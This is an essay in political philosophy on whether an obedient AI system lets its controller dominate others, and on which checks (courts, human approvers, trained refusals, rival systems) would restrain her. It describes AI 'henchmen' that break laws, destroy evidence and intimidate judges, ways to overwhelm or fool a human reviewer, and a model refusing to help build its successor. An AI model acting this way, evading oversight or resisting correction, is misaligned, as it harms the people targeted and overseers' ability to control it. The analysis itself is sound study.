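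A rich man could try to buy the same safety from a security company. If the company could drop him whenever it liked, he would depend on its goodwill for protection from Vera, so he would want a contract that the courts would enforce. Even with one, he would lack part of what republicans want for him. Lovett and Pettit hold that being free as a person means having protection equal to that of others under a shared law. Pettit quotes Cicero's remark that if liberty "isn't equal throughout, it isn't liberty at all". The rich man's guards may keep Vera away from him, but they give his neighbours no added protection.

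Legal protection isn't always necessary. Pettit accepts that social norms, or the prospect of losing other people's esteem, can be enough to stop the powerful from using some of their powers. If Vera cared about her reputation, fear of losing her friends might stop her from openly banning Tomas from a public meeting. That fear would do little to stop her from secretly searching his phone, because nobody would know about the search.

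Finally, most people in the city may never hear of the system. Pettit compares good laws to antibodies in the blood, which make a person immune to a disease whether or not the person knows they are there. Likewise, a person can lack protection without knowing it. Someone who lives in the city for three years and never hears of Vera is under her power for those three years. Readers who can't believe that this person lost any freedom have a reason to reject premise 1, since it and the other premises together imply the loss.

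### Whether Vera dominates the AI

On Pettit's account, the system is not a victim of Vera's domination, even though she controls it more completely than she controls any person. He treats domination as mattering only when natural persons suffer it, individually or as members of a group. He shares this starting point with Kolodny and doesn't defend it against the possibility that some AI systems matter morally. To exclude Vera's system on this ground, one needs to know only that it is not a natural person.

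Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, objects to creating AIs that matter morally for their own sake and desire to serve. Even if they enjoyed their work and could leave at any time, Bales argues, making them this way would impair their autonomy, because everything they wanted would derive from what somebody else wanted, and their makers would have given them those desires in order to use them. Schwitzgebel and Garza, whom Bales discusses, think such servants would lack self-respect, especially if they would give up their existence for a trivial human wish. Bales's objection requires the system to have both moral status and desires, and Bales presumes that today's systems lack the first and arguably the second. Other reasons for creating willing servants might also outweigh it. The objection doesn't apply if Vera's system carries out instructions without wanting anything. But if the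 system matters morally and wants to obey her, its makers may have wronged it even if Vera never gives it a bad order.

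## How oversight of the principal changes the verdict

Premise 4, that nothing outside Vera's own will controls her power, has so far been an assumption. People who learned of her system would probably try to restrain her. They might count on rivals with comparable systems to deter her, or they might put her under some form of oversight. Suppose Tomas's city considers six arrangements:

1. Vera publicly pledges never to use the system against a private person.
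2. Her company adopts a rule against doing so, which she can repeal.
3. A court punishes her if she does it.
4. A second person must approve each of her orders.
5. The developer trains the system to refuse such orders.
6. The people within the system's reach can contest her orders and remove her from command.

A republican would ask whether each arrangement would still hold if Vera came to hate Tomas, whether she could use the system to defeat it, and who would be in charge of it.

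### Conscience and outside checks

Pettit discounts Vera's goodwill and conscience because neither changes what she is able to do. The outside checks he accepts either "remove or replace the interference option", in words Simpson quotes, or keep the power-holder from thinking of it. Such a check acts on Vera's option of interfering with Tomas in the same way that she could act on his options.

Republicans can't easily drop the demand for outside checks. As Simpson points out, if an internal check were enough for freedom, the kind master's slave would be free, and the theory would lose its main example.

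An outside check may be less reliable than a conscience. Vera might be willing to go to prison rather than harm anyone, while the local court convicts only half of the guilty hackers who come before it. Someone who measured freedom by risk would rather depend on Vera's scruples than on the court. A republican would say that only the court controls her, even though it does so poorly.

### Pledges and company rules

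A pledge doesn't change Vera's options. Breaking it openly might lose her some customers, but she could break it in secret without consequence. Companies also drop sincere commitments when their circumstances change. Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, gives the example of OpenAI. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, described advertising as a last resort in 2024, and in January 2026 the company announced personalised advertisements. Abiri blames such reversals on the design of institutions and doesn't think they require bad faith.

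A company rule doesn't constrain Vera if she can repeal it before giving the order it forbids, and neither does an overseer whose powers depend on her. Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, describes Facebook's Oversight Board, which the company set up in 2020 to rule on content decisions and eventually funded with more than $200 million. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg abandoned fact-checking and rewrote the platform's speech rules without consulting or warning the board. Stanger concludes that such an overseer has only as much authority as the company allows, and lasts only as long as the company allows.

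A rule that Vera could repeal only slowly would protect Tomas better. Suppose the system would not act against a private person until 90 days after a public notice of repeal, and Vera could not shorten the wait. During those 90 days her power over Tomas would be only potential. He could move his money and warn his sources, and the city council could step in. If nobody would step in, he would have only 90 days' warning.

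### Punishment after the fact

The criminal law replaces Vera's option of breaking into Tomas's phone with the option of breaking in and going to prison. The penalty would still apply if she came to hate him, but she might hate him enough to break in anyway and accept it. Republicans generally still count such laws as adequate protection, because nobody has better protection against an angry neighbour.

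A penalty also protects Tomas less well when a court can't undo the harm. A court can order his bank to reopen his accounts, but it can't make his sources anonymous again once Vera has published their names.

A more serious difficulty is that somebody has to prove what Vera did. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "AI henchmen" for agents that are loyal to their principals and will break the law whenever this serves the principal's interests. A human accomplice might testify against Vera in exchange for a lighter sentence, but an AI henchman would have no sentence to reduce. Its memory might be erasable. It could work across borders, fabricate or destroy evidence, and try to bribe or intimidate judges and jurors. It might also hide its crimes from its principal, who could then truthfully deny knowing about them.

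Suppose a story by Tomas would cost Vera $10 million and the fine for silencing him is $50 million. If the chance of conviction is 60%, her expected fine is $30 million, so she has good reason to leave him alone. If her system can reduce that chance to 5%, the expected fine falls to $2.5 million and silencing him becomes profitable. The fine would have to exceed $200 million to deter her again. Pettit's comparison of good laws with antibodies assumes that the people those laws restrain can't learn to evade them.

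Some principals may also be beyond the reach of the courts. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine an American president in 2032 who orders a team of military AI agents to assassinate an election rival. The order is plainly illegal, but on one contested reading of a 2024 Supreme Court decision, the president would be immune from prosecution for giving it. If that reading is right, the rival's safety depends on a person or an AI refusing to carry out the order.

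### A second person's approval

Suppose the system carries out Vera's orders only after Ines, a city official, approves them. Under the Can Do test, Vera has no power over Tomas if Ines would reject an order against him, just as the ruler had none when his soldiers would refuse. If Ines approves every order, Vera is as powerful as before. Ines's job therefore needs protection, because Vera could otherwise keep replacing officials until she found a compliant one.

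Even if Ines is independent, she might protect Tomas only because she is decent, and he would then depend on her goodwill instead of someone else's. To avoid this, the city would have to bind Ines too, for example by publishing a list of what she may approve and having a court review her decisions.

Vera could use the system to evade Ines's oversight. If it produced 3,000 requests in an eight-hour day, Ines would have 9.6 seconds to review each one. It could also split an attack on Tomas into a dozen steps that each looked routine, such as an address check at his bank and a change to a delivery drone's route. Or it could search Ines's past for something to threaten her with.

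*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* warns that overseers may keep the formal power to override a superintelligent system without the practical ability to use it. An official faces much the same problem when a person gives the system its orders, because the official must still judge the output of a far more capable system.

The paper also explains why adding more overseers might not help much. A central bank's reasoning may be hard to follow, but legislators can still question its governors and replace them, so the other checks still work when one is weak. If the institution were far more capable than everyone who oversaw it, all these checks would weaken together, because they depend on the overseers' ability to judge what it is doing. Suppose three officials must approve each order, and each fails to notice a disguised attack 20% of the time. If they fail independently,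 0.8% of attacks get past all three, but if whatever fools one fools the others, 20% do.

Ines could check Vera's requests better if she had technical staff of her own, and perhaps an AI system to help her read them. Her oversight also depends on what happens to requests she hasn't read. If they go through automatically after an hour, Vera can avoid review by sending more than Ines can read in that time. If they lapse instead, sending too many only delays Vera's own work.

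### Training the system to refuse

A system that refuses some orders is not fully obedient, so trained refusals bear on premise 2 as well as premise 4. If the system would reliably refuse to break into Tomas's phone, Vera can't break into it by giving that order. The refusal comes from inside the machine, but it is still an external constraint on Vera, as a soldier's conscience is on a commander. It is better than a soldier's conscience in one way, because every copy of the system responds alike and Vera can't get around a refusal by asking another copy. For the same reason, a misleading request that gets past one copy will probably get past them all.

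O'Keefe and colleagues propose law-following AI agents, which are loyal to their principals but refuse to break the law for them. A henchman may also obey many laws, as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit to avoid a police search, but a law-following agent would obey even when it was sure that nobody would find out. O'Keefe and colleagues think programmers don't need to translate a few legal rules into code, as earlier scholars imagined, because AI systems can already read statutes and reason about them. They want the law to impose duties directly on AI agents without giving them rights. They don't insist that agents obey every law perfectly, and they put the most weight on the central parts of criminal, constitutional and tort law.

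A law-following system would refuse to hack Tomas's phone or defraud his bank. It might agree to have drones follow him along public streets if that was legal, or to send his editor many hostile but accurate letters. Vera's power would be limited to what the law allows, so what the law is and who can change it would matter a great deal. If Vera could persuade a friendly legislature to legalise the surveillance of journalists, the system would stop refusing to carry it out.

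Republicans may still prefer a system that follows the law to one that follows its developer's moral views, because the law is public and, in a democracy, citizens have some control over it. O'Keefe and colleagues likewise argue that it is more legitimate to align AI with laws than with values.

They don't expect the market to provide such systems on its own. For the principal, they write, every such constraint is "a tax on the principal's goals", so some customers will prefer henchmen. They suggest that anyone who wants to use an AI agent in a high-stakes setting, particularly government, should first have to show that the agent follows the law. They are unsure when this requirement would be justified elsewhere, so it might not apply to Vera's company.

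Some developers already train their models to refuse certain orders. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution that sets out the values and behaviour the company intends its model Claude to have. Abiri quotes a passage saying that, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, Claude should refuse to help "concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic asks it to. If Vera were an ordinary customer and asked Claude to silence a journalist investigating her, the passage would plausibly apply, and she couldn't delete it.

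The passage concerns how a trained model should respond to a request, but Anthropic, unlike its customers, also writes the constitution and trains the next model. The constitution also doesn't fully cover every existing model. Abiri reports that it is for general-access models, and that Anthropic told TIME that models for the American military would not necessarily be trained on it.

In February 2026, the Department of Defense demanded access to Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused to allow fully autonomous weapons or the mass surveillance of Americans. The department then designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. In Abiri's account, the limits on the department came from a contract, and the constitution played no part. A developer can evidently resist a very powerful customer, but the people those limits protected relied on Anthropic's willingness to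 insist on them. Abiri thinks such questions shouldn't depend on the moral fortitude of one chief executive.

Refusals simply move the domination from Vera to the developer if the developer can remove them overnight and then give the system orders itself. For the developer, the refusals are like the safeguard that Vera could switch off with one command. Tomas would be safe from Vera but not from the developer, which could probably reach many more people than she can. If Vera has her own copy of the model and the skill to retrain it, the refusals don't protect him from her either.

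But the power may shrink when it passes from Vera to the developer. Retraining a large model can take weeks and involve many employees, some of whom might object or talk to a newspaper. If the company relied on the model for its research, the model might also refuse to help build an obedient successor. The developer could then use its power over Tomas less readily than Vera could, and more people would have a chance to stop it.

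If the refusals were permanent, so that not even the developer could remove them, nobody could correct the system if it refused the wrong things, such as a court's order to hand over the records of what Vera had told it to do. A system that resisted every attempt to change it would also raise the worry about machines escaping human control.

In September 2026, Microsoft released a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, described it as a constitution of sorts for the company's future models, according to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). It requires models to accept being shut down, and to fail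 at a task if the only way to complete it is to work around the rules.

These rules would protect people from a machine that wouldn't stop. Vera's system already stops whenever she tells it to, so Tomas's question is which humans are in control. A duty to accept shutdown helps him only if somebody other than Vera can order the shutdown and would do it in time. Microsoft has invited public comment on the draft and plans to use a revised version from 2027, so the public can advise the company, but the company still decides.

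### Who has to hold the check

Republican theorists disagree about who must control even an effective check on power. In *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010), Frank Lovett holds that power is not arbitrary if effective rules, procedures or goals constrain it and everyone concerned knows what they are. In *What is Arbitrary Power?* (2017), Samuel Arnold and John Harris hold that power is arbitrary unless the people subject to it control it. Pettit requires citizens to share control equally, under a system that also protects each of them individually.

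A published law might require the system to close the accounts of any journalist who reports on the police without a permit, and a court might make sure that Vera enforces it exactly as written. By Lovett's standard, she would not seem to dominate Tomas by enforcing this law, although the law may be very unjust. Arnold and Harris would ask whether the people it affects have any control over it. Lovett's standard is easier to meet and verify, but it gives Tomas no complaint of domination against a well-run system of censorship, and many people would think he had one.

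Giving control to the people affected raises the question of how much each person should have. If Tomas could veto every order that affected him, he could stop the system from sending him a bill. According to Simpson, Pettit allows each citizen only an equal share of influence over the state, because anyone with a larger share would dominate the others.

An equal share doesn't guarantee that Tomas will get his way, so Pettit proposes a "tough-luck test". When a city decides to build a prison near someone's home, for example, popular control is adequate if even the unhappy neighbour has good reason to see the decision as bad luck, because the proper procedure would have produced it without any hostility towards them. Tomas could accept a new delivery route past his window as bad luck, but not a vote to have drones follow him and nobody else. Pettit therefore combines elections with the rule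 of law, independent courts and a right to contest decisions, so that a majority can't single out a person it dislikes.

The last of the city's six arrangements comes closest to this. Suppose an office outside Vera's company receives every order that would affect a private person and notifies that person before the order takes effect. If they object, the office suspends the order until a panel of residents rules on it. Residents can also vote to remove Vera from command. These checks would still apply if she came to hate Tomas.

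Ordinary people can do this kind of work. Stanger reports that in 2024 Taiwan recruited 447 citizens by a text-message lottery to discuss how online platforms should deal with deepfake investment scams. The government put their concerns into legislation within months. But those citizens advised on general rules and had weeks or months to be heard, whereas the panel in Tomas's city would need the authority to stop a particular order at once.

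Vera could try to defeat the arrangement by sending orders that the office never sees, by threatening members of the panel or by flooding the city with propaganda before a vote. The system must therefore be unable to act on an order that hasn't passed through the office. Someone else must also be able to cut off Vera's access to the system, because otherwise it would go on obeying her even if the residents voted her out.

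The Roman dictatorship shows the same need for enforcement. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* describes how the Republic could give a dictator full authority in an emergency, but for no more than six months. In 458 BC, Cincinnatus dealt with the crisis in sixteen days and then resigned. The limit held while dictators belonged to a community that could punish them for ignoring it. Vera would have less to fear from her fellow citizens if she still commanded the system when her term ended.

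The table compares the arrangements by the three standards.

| Arrangement | Effective public rules (Lovett) | Control by those affected (Arnold and Harris) | Equally shared popular control (Pettit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public pledge | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Company rule Vera can repeal | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Punishment by a court | Passes if she can't hide the crime | Also needs victims to have some control over the law | Also needs citizens to share control of the law equally |
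| Second person's approval | Passes if published rules bind the approver | Fails unless the approver answers to those affected | Fails unless the approver answers equally to all citizens |
| Trained refusals | Passes if they are public and nobody can quietly remove them | Fails while the developer alone decides them | Passes only if citizens control what the system refuses |
| Power to contest and remove | Passes if the procedure is fixed and works | Passes | Passes if everyone has an equal share |

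The three standards agree that the first two arrangements change nothing. On the others, they differ mainly over who writes the rules. A 2023 Anthropic experiment suggests that who writes the rules affects what they contain. Abiri recounts that about a thousand Americans contributed principles for an AI constitution. Their version overlapped with the company's own by only about 50% and put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility.

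The foreign blogger whose accounts Vera could empty is a harder case. Arnold and Harris's standard seems to require that the blogger have some control over Vera, because Vera's power extends to her. Pettit's account of the state gives control to its citizens, and she isn't one. If a city gave all its residents equal control over Vera, the blogger might be as exposed as before, and the city's voters might not care. She would at least need to be able to contest an order on the same terms as Tomas.

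### Who checks the checkers

If Ines restrains Vera, someone has to restrain Ines, and then someone has to restrain that person. Pettit finds versions of this problem in Dante, Hobbes, Rousseau and Kant, who doubted that a separate body could control a sovereign without becoming a new sovereign. Kolodny argues that the people could persecute someone just by ceasing to restrain the state. His argument suggests more generally that anyone who can lift a check on a power holds that power.

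The argument works well against Ines if Vera is eager to attack Tomas and only Ines's refusal prevents it. Ines could then have him attacked by approving the next request, so she has power over him even though she can't start an attack herself. If Vera has no wish to harm Tomas, Ines's approval wouldn't lead to an attack, so she has no such power. Likewise, a developer has power over Tomas if the refusals it trained into its AI system are all that protect him from a hostile customer. In general, a single person or company in charge of a check has power over anyone the restrained party already wants to attack.

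Pettit replies that a plan for restraining the state doesn't include a plan for stopping. His reply is about a whole people, who in his terms are plan-takers, like the lifeguards. They have ready plans for voting, protesting and challenging officials in court, but none for persecuting Tomas. On this view, the regress ends with a people who can check the state but can't choose a victim. Pettit also divides the state into parts that check one another, so that no single official is anyone's last protection.

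Pettit's reply is strong when doing harm requires coordination, but weaker when harm can result from everyone doing nothing. Suppose it takes 1,000 signatures to suspend one of Vera's orders. If most of the city dislikes Tomas, his petition will fail without any coordination, because each resident can decline to sign independently. One remedy is to let a single person's objection suspend an order until an impartial panel has heard the case. This fits Pettit's view that any individual should be able to contest what the state does.

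Pettit's reply also implies that the residents should be able to stop Vera's orders and dismiss her, but not vote on orders of their own. On Pettit's account, the people can't persecute Tomas because they have no plan for doing it, but an obedient AI could provide one. If a majority could instruct the system directly, they would only have to agree that they wanted Tomas silenced, and the system would work out how. The people would then be able to act on a plan as a single agent, which Pettit says they can't do.

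### What current AI laws let people stop

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), it will require developers of advanced AI with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines for a first violation go up to $1 million, less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also requires published frameworks, and it protects whistleblowers.

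None of these duties would let Tomas stop an order. They fall on large developers, so they wouldn't apply to Vera if she had bought her system from one. Such laws mainly address catastrophes, and closing one journalist's accounts is unlikely to count as a critical safety incident. The published frameworks could still help reporters and voters see what a developer has promised. Whistleblower protection could matter more if it covered an engineer who reported someone using a system against a private person.

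An Illinois law goes somewhat further. From 2028 it will require annual independent audits of large developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026). If the audits covered trained refusals, an auditor could find out whether they work and who can remove them. That would give the public better grounds for trusting the refusals, but an auditor who visits once a year can't intervene when Vera gives the order.

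The federal government has chosen a more secretive kind of oversight. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order under which AI companies can choose to give the government up to 30 days of early access to certain models. Stanger reports that the National Security Agency selects the models through a classified process and the government will not publish the detailed framework. She objects that there is no appeal. Early access might reveal a dangerous model before its release, but the arrangement meets none of the three republican standards. Its rules are secret, and the people the models could affect have no say in it.

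For now, Tomas would get more help from older kinds of law. If he knew about the threat, he could ask a court to forbid Vera to touch his accounts. A law that required his bank to restore a wrongly closed account within a day would help him even if he never found out who had closed it. Vera could still close the account, but he could have it reopened without her permission.

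## How rival principals with comparable systems change the verdict

Tomas's city could also leave Vera's system alone and rely on someone with an equally capable one to keep her in check. Suppose Ravi heads a rival company and alone commands an obedient system as capable as hers. Vera and Ravi would then have reason to fear each other. Whether this helps Tomas, who has no system, depends on what Ravi's system can do and who he would use it for.

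### Reciprocal power

In his 1997 book *Republicanism*, Pettit considered ending domination by making people's resources more equal, until each could defend themselves against the others. He called this strategy reciprocal power. If the defences always worked, nobody could interfere with anybody and domination would end. But Pettit thought people could rarely defend themselves that well. Usually they could only threaten an attacker with retaliation, and he counted a credible threat as interference. So he expected reciprocal power to reduce domination without ending it. He preferred a strategy he called constitutional provision, which gives a public authority the job of preventing domination.

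The worry about threats seems minor if Ravi only threatens to answer an attack, since attacking Ravi isn't one of Vera's basic liberties. It is more serious if he can use the same threat for other purposes. If his system could ruin Vera in response to an attack, he could also use it to ruin her for refusing to sell him her company.

*Domination and enforcement*, a paper on whether freedom requires a state, questions Pettit's preference for public authority. It starts from a society with no state, where people of ordinary strength can all hurt one another. Each depends on the others' restraint, so by the republican definition they all dominate one another, however good they are. Some republicans conclude that only a state could make them free. The paper replies that a state couldn't remove this dependence, because its protection would work only as long as the potential dominators were willing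 to go along with it. If that is right, Pettit can't justify his preference by the definition of domination alone. He needs evidence that public authorities restrain people better than rivals do.

### Whether equals can dominate each other

Republican theorists used to assume that a dominator must be more powerful than the person dominated. Andreas Schmidt's *Domination without Inequality?* (2018) challenges this assumption and applies the argument to gun ownership. His main example is a Wild West town where everyone is a superb shot. Whoever shoots first almost certainly kills, and nobody avenges or prosecutes the killing. The townspeople are perfectly equal, but each lives at the mercy of all the others, so Schmidt concludes that they dominate one another. MacRae's *Does domination require unequal power?* (2024) quotes this example in order to dispute it. If Schmidt is right, people can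 be unfree even when they are all equally armed.

MacRae agrees that the townspeople depend on one another's arbitrary wills but denies that this is domination. He gives three reasons. Domination theorists usually describe domination as servitude or the loss of equal status, and neither description fits people who are exactly matched. The standard examples, such as the kindly master and the benevolent despot, all seem to involve somebody's inferiority. And it would be strange for one party to complain of a power that they also hold over the other. MacRae claims only that accepting Schmidt's view would change the concept of domination more than its defenders realise, not that the view is incoherent.

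His first reason is weaker than it looks. He thinks that equals wouldn't face the kind of pressure to ingratiate themselves that domination theorists object to, but a man in Schmidt's town has good reason to flatter a neighbour who could shoot him, even if the neighbour has as much reason to flatter him. The two would also fail the eyeball test, since they have good reason to fear each other. In his 2026 paper, Pettit says that free people have security against interference that is both adequate and equal, whereas security in the Wild West town is equal but far from adequate.

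The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a further reply, by Bengtson (2022), that Schmidt's examples do involve unequal power. This is plausible when one gunman has drawn and the other hasn't, though before then either could have drawn first.

Vera and Ravi are in a similar position if either could disable the other's system with a surprise attack and then empty the other's accounts. Schmidt would say they dominate each other, and MacRae would say neither does. MacRae's point about complaints has some force here, because Ravi would sound odd objecting to Vera's system while keeping his own. But he might keep it only because giving it up first would be dangerous. In that case, both could reasonably want someone to disarm them at the same time.

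None of this affects Tomas's complaint. He has no system, so his power and Vera's are as unequal as ever.

### A rival who can only retaliate

Suppose first that Ravi's system can strike only in answer to an attack on Ravi himself. Say that ruining him would be worth 10 to Vera, and that his retaliation would cost her 100. If the chance of retaliation is p, her expected gain from attacking is:

10 − 100p

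This is positive as long as p is below 10%. At 5% she expects to gain 5, and at 20% she expects to lose 10. So Ravi can deter her without being certain to hit back, as long as the chance that he will is more than 1 in 10.

Even that may be hard to achieve. Ravi has to find out who attacked him, decide to retaliate and then succeed. If he has a 50% chance at each step, p is 12.5%, which is just enough to deter Vera. If her system gets better at hiding the source of the attack and he identifies her only 30% of the time, p falls to 7.5% and the attack is worth it. She could also aim her first strike at his system. If the strike disabled it 95% of the time, p could be no higher than 5%.

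When the threat does deter Vera, she still has the power to attack Ravi by the Can Do test, because the attack would happen if she willed it, and her own ruin would come afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another view, citing List and Valentini, on which people's powers are roughly what they can do without risking a penalty from others in their society. On that view, reliable retaliation would take Vera's power away.

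Both answers cause trouble for republicans. If a penalty never counts as a check, the criminal law does little for anyone's freedom, because it too works mainly through penalties. If any penalty counts, Vera loses her power over Ravi as soon as he can impose a small one on her. It seems better to ask whether the penalty would still stop her if her wishes changed. A loss of 100 would deter Vera if she stood to gain 10 from attacking, but if she hated Ravi so much that his ruin was worth 200 to her, she would attack even if retaliation were certain. A good enough firewall would stop her in both cases. Retaliation can therefore reduce Vera's domination of Ravi, perhaps to the level that people accept from their neighbours under ordinary law, but only a defence that blocks her attacks can end it.

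Ravi doesn't dominate Vera, since she can avoid his retaliation by leaving him alone. He would dominate her if he could decide for himself what counted as an attack. He could then retaliate for a price cut, whereas a judge who punishes Vera has to apply a published law.

Vera dominates Tomas as much as she did before Ravi came along. Ravi won't retaliate on Tomas's behalf, so p is zero for an attack on Tomas, and Vera would profit from one even if she gained very little.

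### Tomas between two rivals

Suppose instead that Ravi can block Vera's attacks on Tomas, but only if he chooses to. He is then in much the same position as Ines, the official who had to approve Vera's orders. Ravi has power over Tomas whenever Vera is eager to attack, and Vera has power over Tomas too if Ravi wouldn't bother to block her. But unlike an official, Ravi has a business of his own to protect, so he could threaten to stop blocking Vera's attacks unless Tomas drops a story about the business.

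A court could improve Tomas's position by ordering Ravi to block every attack, if it could enforce the order. Ravi would then have much less discretion over whether Tomas was safe. The order wouldn't change the relationship between the rivals, Ravi and Vera, because being able to shield Tomas doesn't give Ravi access to Vera's accounts or protect his own.

Tomas is worse off if Vera and Ravi can each harm him separately, because he then has two dominators. The rivals might deter each other perfectly, and might even be free of each other's domination, but neither would be protecting him. If each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of acting against him every year, his risk over 50 years is about 9.5%, compared with about 4.9% if only one of them could harm him.

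A competitor could still help protect a journalist from Vera. If she attacked him, Ravi might enjoy exposing her, and his system might be the only one able to trace the attack to her. This gives Vera a reason to be careful, but only while Ravi would rather embarrass her than stay on good terms with her.

Tomas could also ask one of them to protect him from the other. If Ravi demanded too much, Tomas could see what Vera would accept, and competition might get him reasonable terms. But he couldn't turn down both. The American labour movement of the nineteenth century saw the same problem with wage work, since a worker could turn down any particular employer but couldn't do without one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the *Journal of United Labor*, which wrote that a worker "cannot produce without giving himself a boss, or master". The political theorist Alex Gourevitch calls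 this structural domination.

In the fourth case, either rival can harm Tomas only if the other stands aside. Whether this protects him depends largely on what standing aside involves. If Vera's attack goes ahead unless Ravi steps in, she has power over Tomas whenever Ravi doesn't care what happens to him. If she doesn't care either, Ravi has the same power, and Tomas again has two dominators. But if an attack can't begin without the other rival's explicit consent, their indifference protects him, and neither can harm him alone. As in the previous two cases, their power over Tomas leaves open whether they dominate each other.

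### When rivals collude

Even a rule requiring explicit consent protects Tomas only as long as the rivals withhold that consent. Vera might let Ravi silence his critics if he let her silence hers. Once they had this understanding, they would dominate Tomas together, whether or not they ever acted on it.

Ravi and Vera may be a capable team even before they agree to collude, but not while each thinks the other would report such a proposal to the police. Because there are only two of them, they could reach an agreement in one conversation, and they might not even have to discuss it. If Ravi does nothing about several small attacks on people he could have protected, Vera will learn that she can rely on him not to intervene.

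The threats that restrain the rivals can also help them collude. Suppose protecting Tomas is worth 2 to Ravi, and Vera could do 100 worth of damage to Ravi in return. By the same arithmetic as before, Ravi will stop protecting Tomas if he thinks there is more than a 2% chance that she will retaliate, even if he is safe from unprovoked attack.

More rivals would make collusion harder if each had a veto. If ten companies could each block an attack, and each had an independent 30% chance of choosing to, at least one would block it about 97% of the time. But if each company could attack Tomas without colluding, he would have ten dominators.

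### A system for everyone

In the last case, everyone in the city, including Tomas, has a comparable system. On MacRae's view, nobody would then dominate anybody through AI, as long as their power was really equal. On Schmidt's view, the answer depends on whether attacking is easier than defending.

If defence has the advantage, each resident's system reliably blocks whatever the others try. This is the strong form of reciprocal power that Pettit thought people would rarely achieve. Even if Vera came to hate Tomas, she couldn't interfere with his accounts. Tomas wouldn't have to rely on Ravi, or on anyone's conscience, because he would control the system that stops her.

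If attack has the advantage, the city is like Schmidt's Wild West with many more gunmen. Suppose a million other people live there, and each has an independent one in a million chance of attacking Tomas in a given year. The chance that at least one of them attacks him that year is about 63%. If his system stops 99% of attacks, his yearly risk is still about 1%. It has to stop 99.9% of them to bring the risk down to the 1 in 1,000 that he once faced from Vera alone.

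Defence may also be easier in some parts of his life than in others. His system could look for weaknesses in his phone and repair them before anyone else's system used them. It could do less to protect his bank accounts, because the bank runs its own security, and it could do nothing about a drone unless it could bring the drone down. His sources are the hardest to protect, because a single successful attack could reveal their names for good. Retaliation wouldn't undo that damage, and it works only if he can identify the attacker.

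Equal systems don't guarantee equal power. Vera might be able to afford 10,000 copies of her system while Tomas runs one, and losing a single bank account would hurt her much less than him. Residents could also combine their systems against someone they all disliked. Giving everyone the same software would not be enough, even by MacRae's standard, if some people had far more computing power, money or allies.

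### Proposals to balance or share power

How comparable real systems are depends on the measure. Hong's November 2026 comparison for Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tied on Epoch's benchmark index. On hand-graded tasks from Epoch's own work, Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable. A short delay can also leave a developer well behind. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, as Kinniment and colleagues found, a developer about seven months behind would have a system with a quarter of the leader's horizon, or about 7 hours when the leader's was 27.

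These figures are only indirect evidence about deterrence, because none of them measures whether one system could stop an attack by another. Rivals may also depend on the same developer. If Vera and Ravi rented perfectly matched systems from one company, that company might still be able to take over both.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a form of deterrence between states. If one state seemed about to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project with cyberattacks or, if those failed, by bombing data centres. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of Mutual Assured Destruction. But a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas here the rivals act before the dangerous system is ready. In republican terms, they try to keep potential domination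 from becoming actual. They therefore avoid having to retaliate against a state whose AI has already disabled their defences, but they must notice the project in time and agree roughly on how much progress is too much.

The arrangement would mainly protect states that can carry out such sabotage, and their citizens, from domination by a foreign power. A country without that ability would have to rely on one that had it, as Tomas relies on Ravi. The arrangement would do little for a journalist whose own government used AI against him, because that use alone wouldn't threaten other states. Hendrycks and colleagues also want to keep dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists and other hostile groups. That makes sense if attack is easier than defence, but it rules out giving every resident a system as powerful as Vera's.

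Forethought's 2025 report on coups focuses more on power inside a country. It treats exclusive access to powerful AI as one thing that would make a coup easier, and recommends sharing capabilities among several parties so that no small group has them to itself. A president planning a coup would find it harder to surprise a legislature or a court that had comparable systems. Tomas would benefit indirectly, since he needs independent courts to protect him from Vera too.

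But each body that receives a system capable of attacking Tomas may become another dominator, so how widely a capability is shared should depend on what the recipients could do with it. A system that found and repaired weaknesses in his bank's software would make all the bank's customers safer from Vera and from Ravi. A court might need a more powerful system to trace an attack. The city could limit that system to investigating complaints from victims, and have somebody outside the court enforce the limit.
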